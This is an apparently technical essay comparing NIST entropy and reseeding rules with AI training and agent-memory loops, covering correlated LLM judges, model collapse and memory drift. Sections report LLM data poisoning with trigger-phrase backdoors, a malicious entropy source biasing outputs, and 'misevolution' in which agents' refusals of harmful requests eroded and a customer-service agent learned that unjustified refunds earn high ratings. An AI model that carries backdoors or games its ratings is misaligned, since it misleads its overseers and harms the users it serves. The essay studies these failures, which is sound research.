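Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly as the panel grows if the errors are correlated. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, it gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

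Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so on ambiguous sentences a shared "error" could be a reasonable difference of interpretation, and the true shortfall may be smaller.

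Changing a judge's instructions adds little independence. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of models and instructions for labelling shopping data were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from another family is more useful than one from the same family but still far from independent.

A different kind of program may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing out reasoning. They counted how often the language models repeated the errors that two decision models, Jev and Decider, had made most confidently.

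| Comparison | Observed | Expected without shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when two models are wrong, Helm (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer when two models are wrong, Hugging Face (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% |
| Accuracy of a nine-judge panel (Kohli) | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Language models repeating Jev's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 96.0% | 50.3% |
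| Language models repeating Decider's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested included versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8, so the problem persists in models from 2026. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Part of the overlap may come from the human ratings, because the raters may have followed conventions that nobody explained to the judges.

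These results are a reason not to copy SP 800-90C's rule about security boundaries. Seven model families from seven companies have separate boundaries by any ordinary definition, but their models learned from much of the same public text. Based on its measured errors, Kohli's panel had the equivalent of about two independent votes, although counting companies would have given at least seven.

### Hostile sources

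NIST lets designers mix in extra noise without crediting it, on the view that doing so may increase security. Bernstein (2014) argues in *Entropy Attacks!* that an extra source can do harm if it is malicious and can observe the others. Suppose a generator hashes three inputs, x, y and z, to produce its output, and an attacker controls z:

1. The malicious source learns x and y before it has to supply z.
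2. It picks a random candidate for z and computes the hash of all three inputs.
3. If the hash starts with four zeros, the source submits that candidate. Otherwise, it tries another.

This takes 16 attempts on average. Fixing eight bits would take 256, and each further bit doubles that number. The rest of the output stays unpredictable, but a small bias can be enough to break DSA and ECDSA, the signature methods described earlier, once an attacker has collected enough signatures. Health tests on z would find nothing, because the submitted values look random on their own and their dependence on x and y appears only in the hash.

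Bernstein concludes that a generator should collect enough entropy once and then stop adding more, because every addition gives a malicious source another chance to influence the output. Barker and colleagues recommend reseeding so that a generator can recover if an attacker learns its internal state. The better choice depends on whether a leaked state or a malicious source is the greater danger. Hashing a weak new input with a good old seed, as Linux does, is safe if the new source has merely failed, but it is not guaranteed to be safe if that source chooses its output after seeing the other inputs.

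A few hostile documents can also affect a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size to make a model produce nonsense in response to a particular phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

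This is a serious problem for any measure based on the share of outside data. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In the weighted-average model of self-training, a share that small could have almost no effect, but a real network can learn a rare response to a rare phrase without changing much elsewhere. Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour in fairly small models, so the number of documents needed might differ for larger models or more complex behaviours.

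Random audits would rarely find the documents. If a collection of 100 million documents contained 250 of them, an audit of 150 would have about a 0.04% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the audit would have to check about 1.2 million documents.

Bernstein's malicious source chooses its output after seeing the other inputs, so it is not independent of them. But an attacker can write a poisoned document without seeing the model, so the document can meet the definition of an external signal and still be harmful. Developers therefore have to ask whether they can trust a source as well as whether it is independent.

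### Tests and records of origin

Data can show that two sources are dependent. In the earlier example, a designer who compared A's outputs with B's would soon notice that they matched. Developers can likewise measure whether two judges share mistakes, if they have enough questions with known answers.

Data alone cannot show that two sources are independent. Suppose source B encrypts each 128-bit output from source A with a fixed secret key and presents the result as new noise. Without the key, no practical test would reveal the connection, although B adds no entropy beyond that of the key. Similarly, two judges might make unrelated mistakes on every question a developer tried, yet share a false belief about something the developer didn't test.

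In *Heuristic and Mathematical Models*, Kelsey ranks passing statistical tests near the bottom of a list of reasons to believe an entropy claim. The top reason is a model of the source, backed by measurements and experiments designed to check it. For training data, the nearest equivalent to such a model would be a record of who published each item and when, which programs helped to write it, and what those programs had trained on.

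Records can be false or incomplete. People can forge dates, paid annotators can paste in a chatbot's answers, and companies do not always disclose how they trained a model. The records available to Kim and colleagues would have suggested that text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 were unrelated, and only a comparison of the two models' errors showed otherwise.

A reasonable rule would require a record of origin before counting a source as independent, and would reduce the source's credit if tests find shared errors. Nine judges with documented, separate origins would start with nine votes and drop to about two once a developer had measured how much their errors overlap. Web pages of unknown origin could still go into the training data, but would get no credit as independent sources.

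Text archived before 2022 is easiest to credit under this rule, but it contains nothing about what happened afterward. To cover later events, a developer would need sources that can document their own observations, such as weather stations, court registries or laboratories that publish their measurements.

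## How much fresh data a loop needs, and when

A trustworthy source helps only if the loop draws on it often enough. NIST has rules for how often random number generators must draw fresh entropy, mainly to limit the damage when an attacker learns a generator's internal state. A training loop needs fresh data to correct errors, so the same schedule may not suit it.

### Recovering from an unnoticed leak

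An attacker might learn a generator's state by breaking into the computer or through a side channel, such as small timing differences that depend on secret values. Barker and colleagues warn that the generator and the programs using it may both fail to detect the leak. Generators therefore need to reseed routinely, whether or not a leak has been detected, to limit how long a stolen state remains useful.

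All of NIST's deterministic generators have backtracking resistance, so an attacker who learns the current state cannot work out earlier outputs. Protecting later outputs, which NIST calls prediction resistance, requires fresh entropy. A generator with a security strength of s bits must take in at least s bits of min-entropy immediately before it produces the output. This is less than the 3s/2 bits that most generators need for their first seed. Reseeding cannot raise a generator's security strength.

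One generator can supply the new seed for another, but an attacker who knows both generators' states can compute that seed. Barker and colleagues therefore say that reseeding provides prediction resistance only if the entropy comes from an entropy source or from an RBG3 generator, which uses fresh entropy for every output.

### NIST's reseeding rules

| Construction | When it takes in fresh entropy | Prediction resistance |
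|---|---|---|
| RBG1 | Never, after its first seed | Never |
| RBG2 | On request or on the designer's schedule, if it supports reseeding; after 2^17 output bits, it must reseed or start again with a new seed | For outputs produced just after a reseed |
| RBG3 | For every output | Always |
| RBGC, root of a tree of generators | From its initial source, on request or on a schedule | For outputs produced just after a suitable reseed |
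| RBGC, lower in the tree | Takes new seeds from its parent or certain other generators | Never |

The RBG2 limit of 2^17 (131,072) bits is enough for 512 keys of 256 bits each. The limit applies when a request begins, so a generator that is one bit short of it may still answer a request of the maximum permitted size before it reseeds.

The output does not get worse when a generator reaches the limit. An RBG1 generator can never reseed, yet Barker and colleagues allow it to produce up to 2^64 bits, about 140 trillion times that limit. RBG2 generators have the lower limit because they contain an entropy source and can reseed.

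An RBG3 generator can XOR fresh entropy with the output of a deterministic generator, or reseed the deterministic generator before every output. If it detects that all its physical sources have failed, it must stop until it has been repaired, tested and given a new seed. If the failure goes undetected, it continues at the strength of its deterministic generator, so Barker and colleagues recommend setting that strength to 256 bits. McKay describes an RBG3 generator that doesn't include fresh entropy in every output as effectively an RBG2.

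### Why small portions can fail

Suppose an attacker knows a generator's entire state when eight bits of fresh entropy arrive. If the generator then produces output that the attacker can see, the attacker can:

1. List the 256 possible values of the new entropy.
2. Compute the output that each would have produced.
3. Keep the value that matches the real output, which reveals the new state.
4. Repeat when the next eight bits arrive.

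After 16 portions, the generator has taken in 128 bits, but the attacker has needed at most 16 × 2^8 = 4,096 guesses. If all 128 bits had arrived before the next output, the attacker might have needed 2^128 guesses.

Dodis, Shamir and colleagues, in *How to Eat Your Entropy and Have It Too*, analyse this "premature next" problem, in which a program requests the next output too early. NIST's minimum of s bits per reseed prevents the attack if the entropy estimate is right. But if a source is credited with 128 bits and supplies eight, the attacker needs only 256 guesses. The paper also notes that, in general, no method can reliably estimate entropy from samples, and that earlier research had found ways to fool Linux's estimator.

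### How Fortuna pools entropy

Fortuna, a design that Windows uses in modified form, does not need to estimate entropy. It distributes incoming samples among several pools in turn and empties the pools into the generator at different rates. In the original design, the first pool contributes to every reseed, the second to every other reseed, the third to every fourth, and so on.

Suppose eight bits of entropy arrive between reseeds and Fortuna divides them equally among eight pools. The first pool contributes one bit at each reseed, which an attacker can easily guess. The last pool contributes only at every 128th reseed, by which time it has collected 128 bits that have not affected any output. An attacker who learned the state before those bits arrived cannot predict the generator's output after that reseed.

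Splitting entropy among pools delays recovery. If the designers had known when the leak happened, they could have paused the output for 16 intervals and then used all 128 bits together. Instead, the last pool may need up to 255 intervals to contribute 128 bits collected after the leak, although the other pools can shorten the wait. Dodis and colleagues prove that every design of this kind wastes some entropy. They estimate that when entropy arrives at a steady rate, their improved version needs two to three kilobytes of fresh entropy to recover, over 100 times the 16 bytes in a 128-bit seed.

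Pools do not stop every attack. Coretti, Dodis and colleagues show in *On Seedless PRNGs and Premature Next* that an attacker who knows the schedule and can influence how much entropy each sample contains can leave each pool with slightly too little when Fortuna empties it. They prove that no generator can resist all premature next attacks unless it starts with a random value independent of its inputs, which practical designs lack. They also prove that Fortuna's schedule works if the entropy of the samples does not vary too much, assuming that the pools lose no entropy.

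### Why Linux stopped waiting

Linux used to reseed its random number generator every five minutes, but only if it had counted at least 256 new bits of entropy. In *is "premature next" a real world rng concern*, Donenfeld (2022) asked cryptographers and other developers whether waiting for that many bits protected anyone in practice.

Heninger replied that Linux should add entropy without waiting. While the kernel saves up entropy, an attacker who knows the state can predict the output without guessing. An attacker who stole the state once could probably also steal it again after the reseed. Ts'o, another kernel developer, considered the problem mostly academic. Harris disagreed and recommended adding at least 64 bits at a time.

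Donenfeld's patch of May 2022 removed the condition and shortened the interval, so after start-up the kernel now reseeds every minute, however little entropy has arrived. This shortens the period of complete predictability but carries the risk of adding entropy in small portions.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Developers of training loops also have to decide whether to train each model only on its predecessor's output or to add that output to all the data collected so far.

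In a simpler version of the earlier heights example, the standard deviation stays fixed at 10 cm, so each model estimates only the mean. The first model learns from 100 real heights, and each later model learns from 100 heights that its predecessor generated. The average of 100 heights typically differs from the mean of the distribution they came from by 10/√100, or 1 cm.

Let mₙ be the mean in generation n and eₙ the new sampling error. If each batch replaces the last, then

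mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After n generations, the expected squared error is n cm².

If the developer keeps every batch, all the older data average exactly mₙ₋₁, because that is how the previous model got its mean. The new batch averages mₙ₋₁ + eₙ but makes up only 1/n of the collection. The next mean is therefore

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

and the expected squared error is

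1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 cm², however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove the same result for linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs. With d inputs, T new samples per generation and noise variance σ², the expected errors are:

- Replacing data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
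- Keeping data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²)

They also discuss a middle course, in which the developer discards the old data but generates a larger batch each time. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, slowly but without limit.

The table gives the typical error in the mean height under each of these policies and in another case, where 10% of each new batch is real.

| Generation | Replace data | Replace with ever larger batches | Keep all data | Real share when keeping all data | Keep all data, with 10% of each new batch real |
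|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 100% | 1.0 cm |
| 10 | 3.2 cm | 1.7 cm | 1.2 cm | 10% | 1.1 cm |
| 100 | 10.0 cm | 2.3 cm | 1.3 cm | 1% | 0.9 cm |
| 1,000 | 31.6 cm | 2.7 cm | 1.3 cm | 0.1% | 0.7 cm |

When the developer keeps all the data but adds no new real data, the real share tends to zero while the error hardly changes, so an alarm based on a low share would be false here too. The 100 real heights remain in the data throughout, and deleting them would be a better reason for an alarm.

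Keeping data preserves what the loop started with but does not improve it. The first model's sampling error never goes away, and if the population grew taller, the collection would not reflect the change. The error keeps falling only in the last column, and it does so slowly because the synthetic heights carry old errors forward. By generation 1,000, the collection in that column contains 10,090 real heights. A developer who had labelled the real heights and used only those would have a typical error of about 0.1 cm instead of 0.7 cm.

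### From averages to single runs

These expected errors are averages over many possible runs, so a few unusual runs can distort them. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves results that hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1 in any single run.

For linear regression with at least three inputs, replacing the data each generation almost surely makes the error grow without limit. Each generation moves the model's parameters by a random step, and a random walk in three or more dimensions eventually leaves any bounded region for good. In one or two dimensions, as in the heights example, the walk keeps returning close to its starting point, even though its expected squared distance grows. If the developer keeps all the data, the parameters almost surely converge, though generally not to the true values.

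Ott also examines models that estimate both the mean and the spread of a bell curve. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, and Mᵢ is the number of samples in generation i, the spread almost surely shrinks to zero whenever 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃ + … is infinite. That sum is infinite for batches of 100, 200, 300 and so on, so they grow too slowly to prevent this collapse. If batches double each time, collapse is no longer certain, but few developers could keep doubling them for long. Keeping all the data prevents collapse even with batches of constant size.

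### Tests on text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories. Each generation started with an untrained model, and the previous generation's model wrote as much new text as the original dataset contained. Every model got worse at predicting the test stories when the new text replaced the old, but stayed the same or improved when the researchers kept all the text.

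The models that kept all the text also trained on more of it. To check whether this explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the other models equally large collections of entirely synthetic text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, as the regression theory predicts.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment did not come from people. The result supports keeping a fixed original collection but provides little evidence about the value of human text.

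A similar test with a model of molecular shapes gave a roughly constant error over eight generations when the data accumulated. For images of faces, the error rose even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data, though much more slowly than when they replaced them, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The researchers also cite work by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. The limit proved for regression may therefore not apply to every neural network.

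Keeping all the data also takes more storage and computation. By generation 100, the collection is 100 times its original size. Training 100 models, each on all the data available to it, means processing 5,050 batches instead of 100.

### How much real data is enough

Researchers have not found a minimum share of real data that works for every loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, that even a small share can cause collapse, and that larger models tend to make the problem worse. Ott describes a result from Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

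A model that stops improving has not necessarily got worse, so this need not contradict the experiments in which models trained safely on mostly synthetic data. Suppose 0.1% of a collection of heights comes from a faulty model whose average is 10 cm too high. The collection's average is then 0.01 cm too high, however large the collection becomes.

| Heights in the collection | Typical sampling error | Error from the synthetic heights |
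|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 cm | 0.01 cm |
| 1 million | 0.01 cm | 0.01 cm |
| 100 million | 0.001 cm | 0.01 cm |

The synthetic heights make almost no difference in the smallest collection but cause nearly all the error in the largest, where collecting more data with the same mixture would not help. The acceptable share of synthetic data therefore depends on how accurate the model has to be and how far the synthetic data are from the truth.

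The amount of real data can matter more than its share. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a theoretical result, also from Dohmatob and colleagues, that enough real data prevents collapse even as synthetic data grows. Without any real data, no amount of synthetic text could restore the original rate of improvement. A developer should therefore record the amount of real data in the loop, its share, and the subjects and dates it covers.

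### Small portions can work for a learner

A generator under attack needs its entropy in large batches, but a learner may not need its data that way. In a loop that replaces all its heights every generation, a developer who can collect ten real heights per generation could add them each time or save them for a batch of 100 every tenth generation.

With ten real heights each generation, the typical error settles at about 2.3 cm. With a full batch every tenth generation, the error falls to 1 cm when the real heights arrive and climbs to 3.2 cm before the next batch. The average squared error is almost the same, 5.3 cm² for the steady supply and 5.5 cm² for the large batches. For the generator under attack, however, small portions left the attacker needing 4,096 guesses, while large portions raised that to 2^128.

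The difference arises because the attacker cancels each small portion of entropy before the next arrives. In the learning loop, small corrections accumulate, but so do new errors, and a very small supply of real data may not keep those errors small. If only 1% of the heights in each generation were real, the typical error would settle at about 7 cm, which is bounded but large enough to make the model of little use.

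Developers of training loops therefore have little reason to copy Fortuna's pools. They could still hold back part of the fresh data as a test set, since documents used in training no longer provide an independent check on the model.

In NIST's rules, Barker and colleagues forbid a generator from using the same entropy-source output twice, because an attacker may have learned it from its first use. A learning loop should reverse this rule too, because the results on accumulation show that it benefits from reusing its real data.

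A training loop can lose external grounding without any visible sign, so its developer should copy the practice of routine reseeding and add fresh data on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm. NIST's figure of 2^17 bits is no help in setting that schedule, because it is unrelated to how quickly a model accumulates errors.

### Moving the reference model

Some reinforcement learning methods also use periodic resets, but for a different purpose. To stop a model from changing too much, developers often compare it with a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training. The model then tries to maximise

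reward − β × KL(current model, reference model)

KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. As training continues, the penalty can grow large enough to prevent further improvement.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and clear the optimiser's stored information about past updates. Replacing the reference resets the penalty for differing from it to zero, so the model can keep changing. They used this method, with other measures to stabilise training, to train a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

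This kind of reset adds no external signal, since the new reference is a copy of the current model. The signal still comes from the checks on the model's answers. If those checks are faulty, the reset lets the model move further from the one that learned from human text.

Small divergences between resets can also hide a large total change. For bell curves of equal width, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means. If a model moves by a divergence of 0.1 before each of ten resets, always in the same direction, its divergence from the original is 10, even though the ten divergences add up to only 1. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the original model and keep measuring the distance from it.

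### What fresh data may not restore

Adding 256 bits of new entropy restores a 256-bit generator at once, however long ago the leak occurred, because the generator has no learned skills to rebuild.

A model may need far more fresh data. Zhang's damaged models recovered much of their ability to predict real text after retraining on a mixture with 10% real text, but they could relearn only what the real text contained. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes collapse as generally irreversible and recovery as nearly impossible, which is too strong as a general claim given Zhang's result.

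A model that trains only on its own output can end up producing a single outcome. According to the review, the probability that a given outcome is the one that survives equals its probability at the start. So an answer that the model originally produced once in a thousand attempts has a 99.9% chance of disappearing, whether or not it is true.

To restore rare knowledge, a developer has to find examples of it again. If it appears in one document per thousand, a random sample needs about 3,000 documents for a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in one per million, the sample needs about three million. One example may not be enough for the model to learn from. If the developer has kept the original collection and knows which subject is missing, searching the collection could be much faster.

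## Agents that learn from their own records

An agentic learning loop can be closed even if the agent's weights never change. The agent's records may be full logs, short lessons or reusable programs. On each new task, software searches the records for similar cases and adds them to the model's input. The agent acts on this input, then writes another record. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* covers this case too, because its theory describes how a system's behaviour changes, whether the cause is new weights or new memories.

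A person can read a false record and delete it, which is much easier than removing a falsehood from a model's weights. But by the time the record is deleted, the agent may have written others that depend on it.

### How a guess becomes evidence

Suppose an agent exports a company's sales records every morning:

1. On Monday, an export of 20,000 rows fails because the server is running its weekly backup. The error message gives no reason. The agent guesses that the file was too large and writes, "The server allows at most 10,000 rows."
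2. On Tuesday, the agent retrieves this note and splits the export into two files. Both succeed, so it adds, "Limit confirmed." One large file would also have worked, because no backup was running.
3. The next Monday, an export of 10,000 rows fails during the backup. The agent concludes that the company has lowered the limit to 5,000.
4. At the end of the month, the agent condenses its notes into one rule, "Always export small files," and deletes the rest. Nothing now shows that the limit began as a guess.

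*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which a faulty stored rule influences an agent's action and the log of that action leads the agent to write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule does not change the logs it influenced.

### Agents that copy their past answers

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned short paths for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The table shows how often they succeeded under four rules for storing new attempts.

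| Attempts the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents usually gave an answer similar to the stored answer, which helped if that answer was right but spread the error if it was wrong.

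To measure the harm, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. The gap between the ordinary and corrected runs kept growing when the agent stored all its attempts, but closed after about 2,000 tasks when it stored only checked attempts.

A test that looked only for copying could not have distinguished these cases, because an agent copies good and bad records alike. Xiong and colleagues tried something close to a health test for individual records. Their software deleted a record if the agent had used it several times with poor results on average. When results were judged against correct answers, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because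 the software deleted useful records that the model had misjudged.

### A sudden loss of notes

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that kept its lessons in one document and had a language model rewrite the whole document after each task. They tested it on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps such as email. At step 60, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without the document. They call this "context collapse".

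This collapse resembles the total failure of a noise source, and a simple test would catch it. The notes shrank to 1/150 of their length in one step, so an alarm for updates that remove at least half the text would have gone off before the agent started its next task. Deliberate tidying could also set off the alarm, and the test would miss a rewrite that replaced true notes with false ones of the same length.

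Zhang, Hu and colleagues prevent the collapse by storing the notes as separate items. A language model proposes small additions, and ordinary code merges them, so no single step rewrites all the notes. Each item also has counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful.

Even this method depended on feedback. In labelling terms in financial documents, the agent's accuracy was 70.7% without notes. With notes, it rose to 76.7% when the agent could see the correct answers after each attempt, but fell to 67.3% when it could not. On financial calculations, however, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% without the correct answers. The agent also improved without them on AppWorld, because it could see whether its code had run successfully.

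### Slow damage from rewriting

Notes can get worse even when all the evidence behind them is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then updated its notes after each puzzle, using the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19. When it instead wrote notes on all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one after 50 rounds.

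The starting score of 100% exaggerates the fall, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, some of them probably by luck. They also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. The drop from the first round to the tenth is better evidence, since luck in choosing the puzzles affects both figures equally.

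More capable agents had the same problem when they could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. GLM 5.2 began and ended at 22%. Part of each fall may be chance, because a peak is the best of several noisy readings.

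To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes.

| Permitted update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| Add new notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add new notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

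The table does not clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting added about seven points, and then hiding the old notes added another 20. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from old notes influencing new ones, which is the closed part of the loop.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested a remedy based on the same idea. Their agent keeps its raw logs, writes fresh advice for each task and discards the advice afterwards. In tests on simulated household tasks and online shopping, they compared this with storing the advice. The agent that discarded its advice did better in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The logs can still carry old errors forward, so the remedy weakens the loop but does not eliminate it.

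A length test would miss this kind of decline, because the notes can get worse without getting shorter. A developer could detect it by giving the agent the same problems with its memory on and off. If the agent did better with its memory off, the notes would be hurting its performance.

### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for an agent becoming harmful through its own learning, without an attacker. In one experiment, a programming agent wrote down lessons from ordinary software tasks over three rounds. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful programs before the three rounds and 54.4% afterwards. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

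The agent's notes came from successful work on legitimate tasks, so checking task success would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by testing the agent on a fixed set of harmful requests that they knew it should refuse.

In a second experiment, Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had apparently learned that refunds earn good ratings.

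The agent had plenty of feedback here, but the simulated customer's ratings measured whether the customer was pleased, not whether the refund was justified. A monitor tracking these ratings might even have shown an improvement. Planted requests for unjustified refunds would be a better test, though ten is a small sample. An agent that mishandled 20% of such requests would still handle all ten correctly about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

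Stored programs can cause similar problems. In another test, agents first wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent skipped a necessary check when reusing a sound tool. Testing each tool only when the agent saved it would miss the second kind of failure.

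### Groups of agents without outside feedback

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two isolated systems of agents that ran for 20 rounds using the small model Qwen3-8B. Agents in one system set each other questions and trained on the results, while agents in the other discussed topics and stored summaries. After each round, the researchers tested whether the agents would follow harmful requests and whether they could tell true statements from common misconceptions.

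Both systems got worse on both tests. Truthfulness fell faster in the system that stored summaries than in the one that trained its weights, but resistance to harmful requests fell more slowly. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries spread factual errors from one agent to the others. The experiment had no comparison group with outside feedback, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from isolation.

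They also claim to prove that an isolated, self-improving group of agents cannot stay safe. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which implies that such a group cannot gain information about human safety standards. But a group that never changed would also satisfy the inequality, without losing anything. The rest of the proof assumes that some safe behaviour has already become too rare to appear in the training samples, so the argument makes decline plausible but not inevitable.

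As further evidence, they describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a closed system. An agent there invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrines for it. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set the agents' beliefs and posting habits. Human users may therefore be responsible for much of the religion.

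Other long-running projects give their agents outside input. *Emergence World* (2026) connects its agents to live external data. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents that talked with people and with each other grew more distinct over time, so long operation does not always make agents alike. Neither project tests a closed loop. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) notes that existing learning loops run for only a few rounds, so explanations of long-term decline are inferred from shorter experiments.

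### Why frequent tool calls do not prove grounding

The sales agent contacted a real server every day, and each response was an external signal. But the agent chose the requests, and its false belief led it to choose ones whose responses could not disprove that belief.

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should have counted:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

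Suppose there was a 30% chance that the server had a limit of 10,000 rows. Exports below that size succeed equally often with or without the limit, so the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 30%, even after 1,000 successful exports. Now suppose that a large export on a Tuesday had a 95% chance of succeeding without the limit and a 1% chance with it. A single success would have cut the chance of a limit to below 1%.

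The survey of multimodal agents describes a related problem. When an agent's own condition determines its next tasks, the choice of tasks adds a second feedback loop, which a fixed schedule would avoid. A developer could therefore have someone else choose some of the agent's checks, or require the agent to run tests that could contradict its stored beliefs.

### Measures for an agent's records

Developers could monitor an agent's records in several ways, but few of the measures below have been tried as alarms.

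| Measure | What it could reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the length of the notes | Context collapse | Untested proposal |
| Share of stored claims that trace to an observation or tool result | Guesses recorded as facts | Untested proposal, though Wang, Panaganti and Zhou traced rules to earlier rules |
| Time since the last outside check | Beliefs the agent has stopped testing | Untested proposal |
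| Results of past tasks that used a record | Individual harmful records | Xiong and colleagues used it to delete records |
| Success on planted tasks with known answers | Harmful changes in behaviour | Researchers used similar tests to measure decline, but not to trigger alarms |

To trace claims, the software would have to record the source of every note and keep that record when the agent merges or rewrites notes. Counting the traced claims could still mislead. For example, the sales agent's claim about a 10,000-row limit traces to a real error message, but the message did not mention a limit. An auditor would need to check whether the source supports the claim, at least for a random sample of claims.

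Wang, Panaganti and Zhou attempted partial tracing. They flagged a rule if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. This fits the idea that errors carry over from rules to their descendants but does not prove it, because agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks.

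Each claim would need its own clock to record the time since its last outside check. A single clock for the sales agent would restart every morning, when the agent contacted the server. A clock for the claim about the limit would restart only after an export of more than 10,000 rows, so by the end of the month it would show that the agent had not tested the claim since the first Monday.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another way to estimate drift. A program converts the agent's memory and a trusted reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures the distance between the lists. This could reveal a broad change of subject or emphasis, but it might miss a small but important error, such as a refund limit of $500 instead of $50, because the two sentences are otherwise identical. The method also requires someone to keep the reference correct.

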